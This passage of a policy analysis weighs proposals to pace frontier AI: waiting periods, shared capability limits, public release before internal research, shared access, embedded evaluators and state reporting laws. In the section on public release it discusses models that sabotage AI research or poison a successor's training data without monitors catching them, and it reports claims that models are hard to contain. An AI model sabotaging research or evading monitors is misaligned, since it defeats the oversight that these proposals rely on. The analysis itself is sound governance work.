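Research would continue during the wait, but with the older model. If researchers work at twice their unaided pace with the old model and three times with the new one, in 90 days they would do 180 days' worth of unaided work instead of 270, a loss of 90. If the new model let them work at ten times their unaided pace, they would lose 720 days' worth. The rule therefore slows research only a little while models improve slowly, but a great deal in an intelligence explosion, when extra time is most valuable.

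Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how much the 60-to-90-day wait would delay AI progress. If the wait began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement, AI that fully automates AI research would arrive about two months later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later. Both estimates are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland says it is generous to assume that the wait would cover every improvement.

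Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it also postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. In Lifland's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research goes on. Keeping the 14-day wait throughout an intelligence explosion would have a larger effect, postponing the two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively.

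Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. If a critical level of capability is six generations of Claude away once self-improvement takes off, as Häggström supposes, waiting 14 days for each generation adds up to 84 days.

Checking compliance would be difficult, because AI companies already use their models for routine work, such as writing code that filters data, and someone has to decide which uses count. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) offers a definition for a related proposal, a cap on the computing power that companies spend on improving capabilities. The definition errs on the side of counting too much, since companies would relabel their work to escape the cap, but it treats work that needs little computing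 as negligible. That exemption works for a cap but would create a loophole in a waiting period, because a new model might need very little computing to give a researcher one excellent idea, so inspectors would have to see who had used the new model and for what.

If the United States adopted the wait alone, it would lose part of its lead over China. Most estimates of that lead are between three and six months, so a two-month delay would use up between a third and two-thirds of it, and a five-month delay might use up all of it. The real loss would probably be smaller, since Chinese developers learn from American models and would slow down somewhat too. But the wait does not restrict sales, so a Chinese company could use a newly released American model for its research while the model's own developer was still waiting.

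Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, and therefore probably an agreement with China. Lifland would pause AI research now, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and resume as slowly as possible if negotiations failed. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable but also wants coordination with China, alongside export controls. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. The measured gaps support this view for precautions that delay development by weeks or a couple of months, but not for those that delay it by years.

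Anthropic has also suggested "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause AI, loosely based on agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but Scientific American found that the proposal lacked specifics. Uses of an AI model are also much harder to count than missiles.

### A common limit on capability

OpenAI's proposal would restrict how capable models become instead of how soon they can do research. Pachocki suggested that developers adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a set milestone. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.76, for instance, gives a perplexity of about 2.1, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between about two equally likely tokens.

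On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman backed limits on how much smarter than people AI can get. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow.

A limit of this kind gives followers time to catch up. If the leader reaches it and stops, a follower five months behind gets there about five months later. This fits OpenAI's view that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. But in the race model, the danger is greatest when teams are level, as they would be when somebody lifted or broke the limit.

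Companies held to the same limit on pre-training perplexity might also be less equal than they looked. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that companies would keep inventing better training methods without using them. If those methods made training six times as efficient over a year, as Epoch AI's estimate of past progress suggests, a company that broke the limit at the end of the year could multiply its effective compute by six in a single training run. The measured gap would have been zero until then. Someone could also leak or steal the unused methods.

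Kaplan welcomed Pachocki's figures and published Anthropic's in return, but objected to basing a limit on loss. Loss doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning, so a company at the limit could keep using it to improve its models, and Lorica notes that reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for later training alone to produce AI that automates AI research.

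Companies could also cheat by making their models look worse, since the rule would forbid perplexity from being too low. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every word containing a Z a probability of zero, and because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, its perplexity is infinite however capable it is. An auditor would easily spot this trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party judged compliance, and they would like it to cover training methods too.

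Altman and Brockman want every frontier developer to take part, but Constantin reports that they have not proposed a first limit, anyone to check it or a penalty for breaking it. OpenAI says its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost" and that cautious companies fall behind without shared rules. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes other executives and researchers who also want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone.

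If American companies alone respected the limit, Chinese developers could reach it within months and then pass it. The gap would close and might reopen with China ahead.

### Public release before internal research

Patel wants to add a condition to Amodei's waiting period. Companies could not use a model to help build its successor until it had been available to the public for at least 90 days. They could take time to add safeguards before releasing it, and they would not have to release every model they trained. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use Mythos for AI research only if Fable, the public model of the same class, was also out. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so Anthropic would have had to wait until September, about five months after it announced Mythos Preview.

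The rule would both slow the leader and make the followers more capable. A company could not secretly pull ahead by doing its research with AI models far better than any its customers had. It could still keep a stronger model to itself for other purposes, such as hacking or political strategy, because the rule covers only building successor models.

Some people object that the best internal models are too dangerous to release, but Patel argues that such models are also too dangerous to use for AI research. If a company's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, they also can't catch a group of agents poisoning the next model's training data. Patel concludes that the problems a company must solve before releasing a model are among those it must solve before using it for AI research.

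The point about monitors is a good one, but the subset claim goes too far, because public release and AI research have different main threats, and a model can be safe against one but not the other. After a public release, the main threat comes from users. If safeguards stop 99.9% of requests for help with weapons and attackers make 100,000 attempts a year, the model will help 100 times a year. A few thousand vetted employees may make no such attempts, so the same model could be reasonably safe inside the company. In AI research, the main threat is that the model sabotages the work without being asked to do anything harmful.

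Whether Patel is right therefore depends on why a company is holding a model back. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because attackers could have used its hacking skills. That is no reason to expect the model to sabotage research. But the insiders who spoke to Axios in November said their companies' models were hard to contain or control. If that is true, Patel's argument applies in full.

A successful release would also prove less than Patel hopes. OpenAI's July test showed that a model can behave much worse without the protections in the public product, so ninety days of public use may be weak evidence of how it behaves in a research cluster.

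Half of the rule is easy to check, since everyone can see when a model comes out, but somebody has to look inside the company to find out whether an unreleased model is doing research. If only the United States had the rule, foreign competitors could use and distil each American model for three months before its developer could do research with it. Patel suggests that released models might refuse to do frontier AI research. That would protect the lead over foreign rivals, but the public would lack the ability that matters most in an intelligence explosion, and the rule would be a weaker check on the company.

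### Open weights and shared access

Publishing a model's weights raises followers' capabilities more than offering a public service does, because the developer cannot withdraw the weights later. It can take a service offline, as Anthropic did with Fable for a time in 2026. A government could require developers to publish weights, and anyone could check that they had done so, but not whether they had kept a better model for themselves. The model would spread whether or not other countries agreed, because people everywhere can download the weights. One country's decision can therefore weaken its leading developer's hold on a capability while increasing misuse in every other country.

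*AI-Enabled Coups*, the Forethought paper by Davidson and colleagues, favours sharing the leader's capabilities among several independent institutions so that no small group has exclusive access. A court, a legislature or an auditor with the leader's best model could use it to search other systems for hidden loyalties or to keep up with what the executive was doing. This adds a handful of users instead of millions, so it should increase misuse by criminals far less than a public release would. It also doesn't help anyone build a competing model, so it should add little to racing.

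The company or government project with the best AI would have to grant the access, possibly against its own interest. The institutions could compare their model's answers with the answers the company's staff get, but the company might hide a stronger model from them. The institutions would also need enough computing power, because an executive who could run a thousand times as many copies would still have a large advantage. A country could do this alone without losing any of its lead over other countries, but for the same reason it would not reassure those that fear domination.

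### Evaluators inside the companies

The waiting period, the capability limit and Patel's rule all depend on someone being able to see what a company does with its internal models. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people got company equipment, workspace and use of internal tools. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does.

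The access has already produced information that outsiders could not have worked out. METR read a private version of Anthropic's risk report and many other unpublished documents before concluding that the company's July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from this review and from METR's separate assessment of the speed-up in the company's research. It removed most of the key evidence from the second, but in both cases it could not stop METR from saying that there were redactions or whether the conclusions depended on the missing material.

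This arrangement can give outsiders a clearer view of AI capabilities without spreading them. METR learns the confidential details and the public learns only its conclusions, so competitors learn little. But everyone else has to trust METR because they can't see the details themselves.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks they shouldn't. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to step aside from an audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take back any authority it has given METR.

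Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its findings. Its finding about the warning threshold was awkward for Anthropic, so METR can evidently say unwelcome things in public. The objection about authority still stands. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but METR has no regulator behind it and can't order Anthropic to do anything.

Amodei's proposed law would partly fix this. It would require all frontier companies to admit evaluators and let the government block a release, or even internal training and use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Lifland supports both ideas but expects disputes over individual decisions, since the science of assessing such risks is still immature.

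OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. The four assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Each works within an agreed scope, so an assessor who studies a model's behaviour may never learn how much of OpenAI's research the model is doing. METR now works with both companies and may be better placed than anyone to compare their internal models, though its confidentiality agreements may not allow it to publish the comparison.

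A country can require embedded evaluators on its own with little disadvantage, because they slow its companies only slightly and do not help foreign developers. But these evaluators provide no information about foreign developers. For example, American evaluators at American companies cannot show whether a Chinese company has a secret model. China also has no particular reason to believe what an American evaluator says about an American company.

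### Reporting laws

Two state laws give the public a more limited view. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

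Under these laws, officials learn what a company has promised and what it admits has gone wrong, but they do not get to examine the models. If it runs from when a company recognises an incident, a 72-hour deadline would have cut the time OpenAI took to report the Medicare breach from about 83 days to 57. OpenAI would still have taken 54 days to identify the breach, and the report would have gone to an American state instead of Australia.

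Some incidents may fall outside the rules. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, although it also counts some kinds of deception by a model. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of Anthropic's frontier models of 2026 used no more than that, according to a company disclosure cited by backslashN. A compute threshold misses a developer that gets ahead through better algorithms rather than more compute.

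Enforcement depends largely on whistleblowers and fines. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers and a much smaller share for the leading companies.

A single state can still have a wide effect, because all the leading American developers do business in California and New York. It has much less power over a Chinese company whose model weights people download. Congress could also override the state laws. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with every rule.
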